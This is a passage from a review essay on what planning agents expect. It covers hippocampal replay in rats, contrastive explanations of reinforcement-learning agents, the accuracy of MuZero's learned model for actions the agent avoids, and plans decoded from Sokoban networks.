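A third view is that replay updates stored values, much as it does in Russek and colleagues' algorithm. Mattar and Daw (2018) propose that the brain should replay whichever step has the largest product of two quantities:

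$$\text{priority}=\text{gain}\times\text{need}.$$

The gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from a state if the update changes what it does there. The need is that state's entry in the successor representation for the animal's current policy.

Suppose the reward at E in our maze rises to 10, and the agent that goes left with probability 0.9 is at S. Updating its value for going right at B would raise the value of B from 0.9 to 9, a gain of 8.1. The need for B is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so the priority is about 0.73. For the always-left agent at S, the need for B is 0, so the priority is also 0, however large the reward at E. On this theory, an animal replays paths it isn't about to take, but it favours those it is likely to reach under its current policy.

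A replay that corrects values for later use need not predict the next choice, so the theory is compatible with part of what Gillespie and colleagues found. The theory is harder to reconcile with how long rats kept replaying an old goal. They stopped favouring that arm within a few trials of finding it empty, so its value presumably needed little correction after that, yet the extra replay continued through at least two further moves of the food.

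Replay could also train a predictive map instead of values. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network in which the connections from CA3 to CA1 learn a successor representation. The network learns one step at a time during slow movement, as in ordinary TD learning, and mostly from the whole sequence during fast replay. A map trained this way would describe whatever mixture of routes the animal replays, which may differ from its current policy.

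Replay may well do more than one of these things. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry's (2018) review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, found support for a role in both memory and planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found signs of both in the same people at different times. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often.

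### From a path to an outcome

A decoded path identifies only places. To expect an outcome, a rat must also connect the path with what it would find there, such as food or a shock. Gillespie and colleagues' rats show that a rat can replay a place without expecting food there. Replay of an old goal peaked several trials after the food had gone, when the rats' visits suggest that they no longer expected to find any.

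Place cells may represent the route a rat is about to take rather than its destination. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports recordings from six rats on a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. Firing in the start box and on the shared stem differed depending on which route the rat was about to take. But the patterns for the two routes to the same goal were no more alike than expected by chance, so the cells were not signalling the goal itself.

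Threats raise the same problem. Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats replayed a place where they had been shocked and then avoided it. This replay fits an expectation of harm. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, however, most replay occurred at the main feeding site between trials, and only two of four rats had any just before entering the arms. One of them twice replayed a path up an arm with a shock and then chose the safe arm. With so few events, we can't tell whether the replay influenced the choice.

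Some cells do respond to reward itself. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A Dedicated Population for Reward Coding in the Hippocampus*, found cells that were active at rewarded places in different environments and whose fields moved when the reward moved. If such cells fired during a sweep down an arm, that would be better evidence that the rat expected reward there than the sweep alone.

Van der Meer and Redish (2009) found evidence of this kind in the ventral striatum, an area involved in learning about reward, while rats ran a maze on which hippocampal sweeps occur. Cells that responded to food were also active at a difficult junction and just before rats corrected a wrong turn, although there was no food at either place. This activity faded as the rats' behaviour became automatic. These results suggest that rats anticipate reward while they deliberate. However, the sweeps and the reward signals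 were recorded in separate experiments, so we can't match a particular reward signal to a particular arm.

The clearest evidence about a forgone option comes from Steiner and Redish (2014). Their rats went round a ring of four feeding sites, each with a different flavour of food. When a rat reached a site, a tone signalled how long it would have to wait for the food, and the rat could stay or move on. When a rat had skipped a short wait for a flavour it liked and then came to a site with a long wait, it often looked back at the site it had left, and cells in its orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum became active in a pattern associated with that site. The rat was then more likely to accept the long wait. Steiner and Redish interpret this as regret, rather than disappointment at a bad offer that the rat did nothing to cause.

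The activity reflected the missed action more than the missed food, so it is better evidence that the rats represented what they could have done than that they represented what they would have received. The alternative was also a one-time deviation, since the rat would have waited at one site and then continued its round. The expectation was probably accurate, because the tone had already signalled the wait and the rats knew the flavours.

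### Interfering with replay

Recordings can't show whether a rat uses the paths that researchers decode. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted sharp-wave ripples with electrical stimulation as rats learned an alternation task on a W-shaped maze. The interruption made the rats worse at choosing the next outer arm, which required remembering the last one they had visited, but they still returned to the centre normally. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) used light to prolong ripples, which improved rats' performance on a memory task. Cutting the ripples short made performance worse.

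Both methods affect ripples whatever path the rat is replaying, so they can't separate planning from memory. Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) came closer by decoding replay as it happened and interrupting it only when it matched one of two environments. The rats later had trouble remembering where the food was in that environment but not in the other. This shows that the content of replay matters for memory, but the interruptions came during rest rather than right before a choice.

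The theta sweeps are harder to isolate. Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) suppressed the medial prefrontal cortex in rats doing the task with four feeding sites. The rats hesitated less and had fewer and weaker theta sequences. This links the sweeps to hesitation, but suppressing a large area of cortex could reduce both without one causing the other. A more direct test would be to interrupt hippocampal activity only when it represents one particular arm, shortly before the rat chooses. If rats use these sequences to compare options, their choices between that arm and the others should change.

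## Belief maps and contrastive explanations of trained agents

Researchers who train an artificial agent can add a predictor of future states that learns from the same experience as the agent, so they don't have to decode the agent's expectations as they would a rat's. Several groups have done this to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. But the agent may not use the added predictor, in which case the forecasts could be correct without being what the agent expects.

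### Why action values are not enough

Yau and colleagues argue that the predictor must be in place during training, because nobody can recover the expected future states from the finished action values. Their proof uses a small problem without discounting. From the start $s_0$, the agent goes up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, then goes up or down once more to end the episode. At $s_1$, the reward is 2 for going up and 1 for going down, and at $s_2$ the rewards are reversed. Both first actions are therefore worth 2, and an observer who knows only that the agent values $s_0$ at 2 can't tell which route it expects to take. Comparing the agent with others that have similar values wouldn't help either, since those agents may take different routes.

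This is correct for a single value, but an observer with the whole table of values and a map of the environment can infer more. At $s_1$ the values are 2 and 1, so an agent that picks the highest value will go up. The observer can't predict only the choice at $s_0$, where the values are tied. A Q-learning agent, however, has no map, and its values depend on the transitions it happened to experience. The undertrained blackjack agent described at the start had a low value for drawing another card, which could come from expecting to go bust or to lose to the dealer's hand. Tracing the agent's choices through the real game would give the real odds of each, rather than the odds in the experience that produced the value.

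The proof also doesn't cover a neural network's activations. Two networks can give the same action values and still differ in their activations, which may contain information about later states. The proof rules out only methods that start from the values, and a probe starts from the activations. This is narrower than Yau and colleagues' conclusion that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind. Their conclusion is stronger for an agent that keeps its values in a table, because the table is all it has, but it is less clear in what sense such an agent expects future states.

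### A map that learns beside the values

The predictor that Yau and colleagues add is a belief map, a successor representation whose rows $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ count visits to pairs of states and actions instead of states alone. Whenever the agent updates $Q(s,a)$ after a step to $s'$, it also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbf{H}(s,a)+\eta\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*)-\mathbf{H}(s,a)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

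This is the successor representation's TD update applied to state-action pairs, except that the next action is always $a^*$, the action the agent currently values most at $s'$. The map therefore describes the agent's greedy policy. During training the agent also explores at random, so its behaviour policy differs slightly from the greedy one.

The map is consistent with the values if multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives the action value for every state and action:

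$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R}=Q(s,a).$$

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training. At the start, the map and the values are all zero, so both sides are zero. Suppose the condition holds before some update. Multiplying the updated map by the rewards gives

$$(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big],$$

which is the new value that Q-learning computes. The condition therefore survives every update, even while the agent's values are still wrong. When the researchers recalculated the action values from the maps in one of their experiments, the results matched the stored values except for rounding errors.

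The zero starting values matter because expected visits don't account for whatever remains of a nonzero starting value. If every action value started at 5 and the learning rate were 0.1, about 35 per cent of that 5 ($0.9^{10}$) would remain in a value after ten updates.

Consistency alone is a weak test of the map. A Q-learning agent that has explored our maze thoroughly values turning right at S at 1.62, and its map for that action gives S 1, B 0.9 and E 0.81. A map with 1 for S and 1.62 for C would give the same value, although C is the wrong destination. The real map is credible because every experience that changed the value also changed the map, at the same time and by the same fraction. For an agent with a table, the map accurately records where the values came from, including any errors. But the agent never uses the map, so deleting it would not change how the agent acts.

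The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks. Yau and colleagues point out that random initial weights break the first step of the induction. The second step fails too, because adjusting a network for one state changes its output for others, and two networks will generalise differently. In their experiments, the map had its own network, larger than the one for the action values. Both networks learned from the same experience, but for a rarely visited state the map could give a forecast that had not contributed to the agent's value estimate. The researchers acknowledge that such a failure could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

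### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

After 500,000 games of simplified blackjack, the map for drawing a card at a total of 10 showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. For the undertrained agent, Yau and colleagues show a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. No single card can take 7 past 21, so the busts this agent expected had to come from later draws. The agent's map reflects the odds in its small store of games, whereas a simulation would use the real odds. Learning the map during training therefore keeps the agent's mistake visible, which is the best argument for doing it.

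The map can differ from a simulation even when the agent is not mistaken. In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 coarse states, and found that the map was more spread out than the path of a simulated run. They suggest this is because the same exact start always leads to the same run, but the agent sees only the coarse state, and small differences between starts soon grow. Simulating many runs from starts that the agent can't tell apart would be a fairer test of its accuracy.

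In the third environment, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible routes overlaid, which narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi drove on. To explain a choice, Yau and colleagues compared the map for the best action with the map for the second-best. In one state, the two maps showed different but equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in their proof. When a deep network learned the task, the contrasts were similar but fuzzier.

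In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was. The update rule follows that action with the best one, so its map must contain one wasted step and then everything in the map for the best action. The contrast is therefore between the agent's policy and a one-time deviation from it. A taxi that always took the second-best action in this state would never move again, but neither map contains that outcome.

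### Simulating the alternative that a user has in mind

People who question an agent's choice often have a longer alternative in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, give the example of asking why an agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. They call the alternative the foil and turn it into a policy by adding a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's learned values $Q_t$:

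$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a).$$

The bonus favours the actions in the user's question. It is scaled by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state and $\sigma$ sets how far the foil extends. This factor is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and almost zero by $3\sigma$, so the foil policy follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's usual choices. It is a different policy rather than a single deviation, because it can depart from the learned policy in many successive states.

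Van der Waa and colleagues then simulate both policies, find the most likely path for each, and translate the states along it into terms such as "next to a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that appear on one path but not the other. To run the simulation, they need a model of how actions change the state, which is either the known rules of the environment or a separate learned model.

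The forecast therefore comes from the simulation model. The agent's values affect which moves are simulated, but not where those moves lead. If we applied the method to the overcautious blackjack agent and simulated the game with the real rules, we would get the correct chance of going bust, and the explanation would leave out the false belief behind the agent's caution. The method suits a user who wants to know whether the alternative would have worked, but it may mislead one who wants to know why the agent rejected it.

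### Predictions that the agent acts on

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that such simulations are not tied to the way the agent computes its preferences. Predictions learned beside an agent have the same weakness, because the agent may not take them into account. Their solution is to make the agent choose by its predictions. One network predicts the future totals of features chosen by the designer, such as engine use or a safe landing. These predictions are general value functions, like Horde's, for the agent's own greedy policy. A second network, $C$, turns the list of predictions $Q_F(s,a)$ into an action value:

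$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

The reward trains only the second network. The first learns only from the features, so training for reward cannot make the predictions encode something other than what their labels describe.

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, Lin and colleagues divide the difference in value among the features. If $C$ is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its two predictions. For other functions, they move in small steps from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's, average how strongly the value responds to each feature, and use that average in place of the weight. The contributions add up to the difference in value. To keep the explanation short, they also pick out the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. If the contributions are $+5$, $+2$ and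 $-3$, that set contains only the $+5$.

The agents learned about as well as ordinary deep Q-learning agents in cartpole and a lunar landing game, and at least as well in Tug of War, a strategy game built in *StarCraft II*. To check the agents' predictions, Lin and colleagues simulated each agent's policy from a set of test states after every possible first action. The prediction errors were small by the end of training in all three games. These agents do use their predictions, but the test covered only one-time deviations from their policies.

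The explanations also exposed flaws. When the cart was close to the right edge of the track, one agent pushed left, mainly to stay within bounds. In the mirror-image state, it should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearer edge. The explanation showed that the agent gave too much weight to the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues presume that it had rarely met such situations in training.

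In a game of Tug of War, an agent lost its base in the bottom lane because it bought only one building there, although it could afford a proper defence. It predicted that a larger purchase would successfully defend that lane, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. The agent had foreseen what the rejected action would achieve but valued it too little. It had never lost to such an attack in training. From the action values alone, an observer could not have told whether the agent had undervalued the defence or failed to foresee it.

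*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the action value by time. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With $\gamma=0.95$, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. Instead of a single value for each action, the network predicts the expected discounted reward at each step: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down. The agent adds up each list and chooses the action with the larger total, so it acts on these predictions. When the researchers trained the network only to get the total right, it did not learn the correct list, which is another case of value ambiguity, over time instead of places.

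Towers and colleagues applied the method to existing agents for Atari video games by training a student agent to imitate each one while learning the lists. The students scored about as well as the originals, with 399 against 387 in *Breakout* and 1,444 against 1,324 in *Space Invaders*, and their total values were also close. But the lists contain the student's expectations, and the original agent may have reached similar totals in another way.

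One contrast from the game *Seaquest* shows the effect of a one-time deviation. The student predicted a slightly later reward if it waited than if it fired at once, and after that the two forecasts were the same. Towers and colleagues assume that the agent would fire soon after waiting anyway. The forecast therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agent stopped firing altogether.

### What happens at each step

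Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict when events will happen as well as when rewards will arrive. Their main example is a taxi that can run out of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic on every move. They criticise van der Waa's method for following only the most likely path. On a ten-move trip, the most likely path has no delays, but it occurs only about 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An explanation based on that path would leave out the risk of running out of fuel.

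For a policy $\pi$ and an event such as picking up the passenger, Ruggeri and colleagues predict the probability that the event happens $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They first learn how many times the event is expected to happen within one step, two steps, and so on. Each prediction after the first uses the prediction for one fewer step from the next state. Because no prediction is learned from its own estimates, the method avoids the runaway errors that can occur when an agent learns about one policy from another's data. Subtracting the nine-step total from the ten-step total, for example, gives the probability that the event happens on the last of the ten steps.

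The method needs off-policy data from a more exploratory policy to cover the actions that $\pi$ never takes. The predictions still describe what happens if the agent returns to $\pi$ after its first action.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and reach the destination after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18 or later. An observer can use this to find the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan.

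The predictors were trained only after the taxi's policy was fixed, and the taxi doesn't use them. They describe what its policy leads to, regardless of what the taxi learned about the consequences during training. Similar predictors for the overcautious blackjack agent would learn the true chance of going bust if we trained them on enough games played by other policies, but a belief map learned from the agent's own games would keep the agent's error.

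Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities calculated from the rules, both for actions the policy chose and for those it did not. The table gives the results in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
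| Drop-off | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic delay | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Movement | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The typical errors support this, but they include many steps that are easy to predict because the event is almost certain not to happen. In four of the six rows, the largest errors are much worse for actions that the policy did not choose. A user who asks about a rejected action could therefore get a badly wrong answer in a few states. The tests also cover only one-time deviations, in a world small enough to calculate every answer.

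### Whether contrasts help people

In a survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people chose between pairs of sample explanations and tended to prefer those about the agent's whole policy to those about a single action. But the best action in the example was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial. The survey also measured only people's preferences, not their understanding.

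*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested how well people understood an agent's priorities. Participants watched a simulated car on a motorway and judged which of two rewards, such as driving fast or changing lanes, mattered more to it. Some saw videos of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action once and then followed its policy for several more steps. Others saw bars showing the value the agent expected from each type of reward, and a third group saw both.

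Among 115 people, those who saw the videos answered 42 per cent of questions correctly, those who saw the bars 45 per cent, and those who saw both 64 per cent. A group that saw only the agent's actual behaviour scored 31 per cent. A second study, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave similar results. The bars come from predictions that the agent acts on, while the videos come from a simulator, so people did best when they saw the agent's expectations alongside the real consequences. Even so, 53 per cent of people in the second study ranked the combination last.

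Amitai and colleagues trace a weakness in the videos to forcing only a single action, which the car could often undo straight away. When they picked states with a large gap between the values of the actions, the two paths were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

A longer alternative is also harder to follow. *ACTER* (2024) describes a 60-person study in which one group saw a different course of action that would have prevented an agent's failure, while the other saw only which past action to change. The fuller explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure, a task that required reasoning about long chains of events.

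Contrastive explanations can also take extra effort to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze from a decision tree. Some trees described the agent's full policy, while others described only where it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. People answered faster with the full trees when both trees were large or when the full tree was the smaller one. The contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were much smaller. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the result may not apply to people who find such tasks difficult. The study also tested only descriptions of what an agent does, and contrasts between expected outcomes may work differently. Lin and colleagues left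 to future work the question of whether their explanations help people find an agent's flaws.

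## MuZero's model and the policies it never ran

Most of the predictors in the previous section assume that the agent returns to its own policy after one different action. An agent that plans has to compare longer sequences of actions before it acts. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a learned model and plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Researchers can give the model any sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never choose, and compare its predictions with what happens when those actions are taken.

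MuZero consists of three networks, which *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes. An encoder turns the current observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network estimates the value of any hidden state and gives a probability for each action there. These probabilities are called the policy prior. None of the networks predicts what the agent will observe next.

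To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows actions down the tree until it reaches a new one, where the dynamics network supplies the next hidden state and the prediction network supplies its value. At a hidden state $z$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

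Here $Q$ is the average value found so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the prior in our maze gives left a probability of 0.9 at S, and the search has tried left eight times and right once. The second term is then 0.375 for left and 0.19 for right, so if $Q$ is the same for both, the search tries left again. After the search, MuZero chooses a real action, and the more often the search tried an action, the more likely MuZero is to choose it. These probabilities are its behaviour policy, which usually plays better than the prior alone.

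In training, MuZero encodes an observation from a recorded game and feeds the dynamics network the actions the agent then took. At each step, it trains the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities towards targets from the real rewards and the results of its searches. The dynamics network is therefore never trained on action sequences the agent didn't play.

### Value equivalence

A model trained this way has to give the right values, but it doesn't have to resemble its environment. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every policy and function in those sets, a Bellman update gives the same result with the model as with the real environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses a version that needs only the set of policies, in which the model must give the correct long-run value of each policy from every state.

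Whether a model is value equivalent depends on which policies are in the set. Suppose a model of our maze is correct except that it has a right turn at B leading to D instead of E. For the always-left policy, it gives the correct value from every place, including 0.81 from S. For the always-right policy, it gives 0 from S instead of 1.62. The model is therefore value equivalent for the first policy but not the second, and an agent planning with it would never find the better route. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

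### Scoring the sequences the agent would not choose

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate MuZero's model remains for behaviour that differs from the agent's own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted sum of rewards that the model predicted with the sum in the real environment.

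Even for the agent's own behaviour policy, the model's errors were close to zero only over one or two steps. They grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout.

The researchers then took states from the agents' own play and scored every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games. Cart Pole has only two actions, pushing left or right, so each state had 256 sequences. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three games and throughout training, and it became clearer in later stages, perhaps because the agents' choices had become less random and their data less varied.

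Many of these are sequences MuZero could have taken but didn't, since it chooses its actions partly at random. In another experiment, He et al. used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that the agent later learned. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge. Over 50 steps, the errors were larger and the effect was clearer.

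### Search without the prior

An agent will struggle to find a better policy by planning if it can't recognize that the policy is better. To test this, He et al. ran the search with a uniform prior, so that it didn't favor any action in advance. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that a good value network couldn't compensate for a bad model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the real environment's rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

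Restoring the prior improved planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning then did better than the prior alone, but the gain was much smaller than with the real rules. In Breakout, planning never beat the prior. A good prior makes search more efficient even with a perfect model, but in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it made a bigger difference with the learned model than with the real rules, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. In Cart Pole early in training, the model's errors along the simulated paths were also smaller with the prior than without it. The researchers conclude that the prior keeps the search in places where the model is accurate.

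The complete failure of free search probably overstates how bad the model is in normal use. The search looked up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but the models had been trained on only 10 and 5 steps. The long horizons, as well as the unfamiliar actions, could have caused the failure. In ordinary play, MuZero stops each simulation when it reaches a new hidden state and uses its value network there.

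We can easily read out what MuZero expects from a sequence of actions by rolling its model forward through that sequence. This gives the predictions that the search would use to choose an action. However, these predictions are often wrong for actions the agent is unlikely to take, and the agent may never have computed them, because the prior steers the search away from such actions. In that case, the readout tells us what the agent would predict if it considered the sequence, rather than an expectation that influenced its choice.

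He et al. caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of model. They tested only one training loss and three deterministic environments, mostly over short horizons. They also started every test from states that the agents reached in their own play, so the results don't measure how accurate the models are in states far from those the agents usually visit.

### How play survives a wrong model

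Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures, using two board games (9-by-9 Go and Gomoku) and three Atari games. The final models were less accurate on games from the start of training, when the agent played very differently, than on recent games. The pictures also became blurrier as the model looked further ahead, especially in the Atari games. The Gomoku search trees contained impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, and the pictures of these were also blurred. But when the model continued past the end of a game, its values still reflected the correct winner for about ten more moves.

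MuZero still plays well partly because its search averages many values. In Go, an average over 15 or 30 imagined steps was much more accurate than a single value, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and *Ms. Pacman* performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations. The researchers measured the effect of averaging along actual games. On lines of play the agent avoids, the errors might all be in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove them.

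Some errors would remain even with better coverage. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that losses like MuZero's can favour the wrong model when the model makes random predictions, however much data there is. Suppose an action leads to a place worth 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a place worth 0. The loss compares the value of one randomly predicted place with the value of the place actually reached. A model with the correct odds has an average squared error of 42, while a model that always predicts the better place has an error of 30. Training would therefore favour the second model, which values the action at 10 instead of 7. Subtracting an estimate of the model's variance from the loss corrects the model's training. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic.

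### Models that predict observations

Dreamer, another family of agents, learns its model by reconstructing what it observes. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), DreamerV3 predicts the next hidden state and reward much as MuZero does, but must also reconstruct the next input, such as an image. He et al. suggest that this richer signal might help a model generalise when data are scarce, but leave the question open. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding reconstruction to MuZero made its model more faithful, but hardly changed how well the agent played or what planning contributed.

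A model trained by reconstructing observations still depends on the agent's own behaviour. DreamerV3 learns its model from transitions its policy generates, as *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) explains, and then trains the policy largely on imagined runs of about 15 steps. *Tape* (2026) tested a model of this type in worlds whose rules had changed. Its one-step error rose from 0.12 to 0.15, but the error grew about fourfold over 16 steps. This shows how small errors build up, though a change in the rules is a different challenge from a change of policy.

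*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) explains why a model with low average error on the agent's own data can still be badly wrong about other policies. In its example, the agent almost never enters one region, where every reward is negative. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, but visits are so rare that the error barely affects the training loss. Because of that predicted reward, the best policy according to the model goes straight to the region.

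They also prove a bound on the difference between a new policy's return in the model and in the real environment. The bound depends only on the model's errors on the old policy's data, but it holds only if the new policy makes no action more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as before. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that turns right with probability 0.1 could raise that probability to just over 0.11. With $\gamma=0.997$, which He and colleagues used for Cart Pole, no action could become more than about 0.3 per cent more likely. A model may be accurate well outside these limits, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

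### Wrong values, right rankings

Some researchers now test robot policies in video-generating models before running them on a robot. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained such a model partly on data from OpenVLA, a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They then ran OpenVLA in the video model, both unchanged and with random noise added to its actions. A vision-language model judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The table compares these success rates with those from a conventional simulator, which were treated as the true rates.

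| Policy | Simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average over four groups of tasks | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With noise of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model's scores were too low for the familiar policy and much too high for the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it also scored the least noisy of them higher than OpenVLA (0.50 against 0.42), although OpenVLA succeeded about seven times as often in the simulator. The gap between the two scores is within the margin of error, but the scores clearly did not reflect how much better OpenVLA was.

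A model's rankings of policies, like Horde's rankings of actions, can be accurate despite large errors if the errors are similar for every policy. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks, using a model fitted to pooled data. The model ordered about 98 per cent of pairs correctly on one task and 90 per cent on the other, even though its predicted returns on the second task never exceeded 137 and the best policy achieved 171.

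This accuracy did not carry over to policies optimised against the model. For each task, the researchers trained ten policies further inside the model without updating it. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22 points on a task where the best return was 116, and by 29 points on one where it was 171. Their predicted returns did not rise on average either, so the policies had not simply learned to exploit overestimates. Such exploitation is still a risk in robotics. *WoVR* (2026) warns that long imagined runs can end in false successes, which then reward the wrong behaviour.

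One remedy is to keep collecting real data as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training method that adds runs of the updated policy to the model's training data, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

Models can also be useful for alternatives closer to the agent's own behaviour, such as actions its policy proposes but does not take. In an experiment from *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a policy proposed four actions at each step of a game and carried out only the first. A world model predicted what the others would have led to, and the policy improved when it learned from these comparisons. It did not improve when it learned to favour whichever action it had proposed most often. The reliability of the comparisons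 varied with the gap between the predicted values, so they still had to be checked against real outcomes.

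## Plans decoded from Sokoban and chess networks

MuZero's model is a separate network, so researchers can run it on any sequence of actions. Many agents are model-free and have no such network. They learn only a policy and value estimates, and are not trained to predict the next state. Researchers have nevertheless found information about moves many steps ahead in some of these agents that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. Most of what they decode is the plan the agent goes on to follow, which is an expectation about its own policy. They have also found some evidence of plans that an agent considers and then drops, but much less evidence of what it expects those plans to lead to.

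### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. It keeps a memory from one step to the next and processes each observation several times before acting. Although it has no world model, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, as if it used the time to plan.

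Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside such an agent. Their network has three layers and runs through them three times per step, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8-by-8 board, so they guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. They defined two things that it might record for a square. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. The other is the direction from which the agent itself will step onto the square, if it ever does. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

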